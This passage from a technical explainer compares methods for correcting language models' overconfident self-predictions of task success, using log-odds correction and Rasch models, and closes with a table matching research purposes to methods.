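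We can also get part of what the joint model offers with less effort. Suppose we have data on B only from the original three tasks and want to correct its stated chances on new ones.

| New tasks | B states | Minus 17.7 points | Minus 1 in log-odds | B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = −4 | 99.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| b = 0.5 | 62.2% | 44.5% | 37.8% | 37.8% |

The log-odds correction works on both sets of tasks, and we can estimate it from B's own results with an ordinary logistic regression. It doesn't require other models' results or an explanation of why B is overconfident. It works so well here because the example assumes a constant gap, a sensitivity of 1 and no noise, so a researcher would need to check whether it also works on new kinds of real tasks.

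Other models' results are valuable when the new tasks look easier than they are. Suppose B predicts a 73% chance of solving a task, and the usual correction lowers this to 50%. If other models have nearly always failed the task and its estimated difficulty is 2, the Rasch model, which uses only results, gives B a 12% chance. Adding B's self-prediction is worthwhile only if it improves predictions on held-out tasks, and the evidence that language models can identify their own particular strengths is still weak.

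The cheapest adequate method therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Purpose | Least demanding method that serves it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to trust one model on a fixed mix of tasks | A calibration curve and AUROC, with the stated chances corrected to match | A fresh sample of tasks from the same mix |
| Deciding how many attempts to give each task | Capability calibration | Many attempts at each task used to test the predictions |
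| Comparing models that took different tests | A two-stage analysis: a Rasch model of the results, then each model's gap in log-odds | Tasks that link the tests, and models that perceive the tasks alike |
| Comparing how well models tell their right answers from their wrong ones | Meta-d′/d′ for two-way choices, or AUROC if the models are about equally accurate | Thousands of answers per model |
| Explaining why a model is overconfident | A joint model, together with bets, predictions about other models or estimates of human time | Several models, repeated attempts and extra questions |
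| Predicting success on new tasks that other models have attempted | A Rasch model of the results, without self-predictions | Some old tasks attempted by the same models |
| Predicting success on new tasks that no model has attempted | Self-predictions corrected in log-odds | A check on tasks of a new kind |
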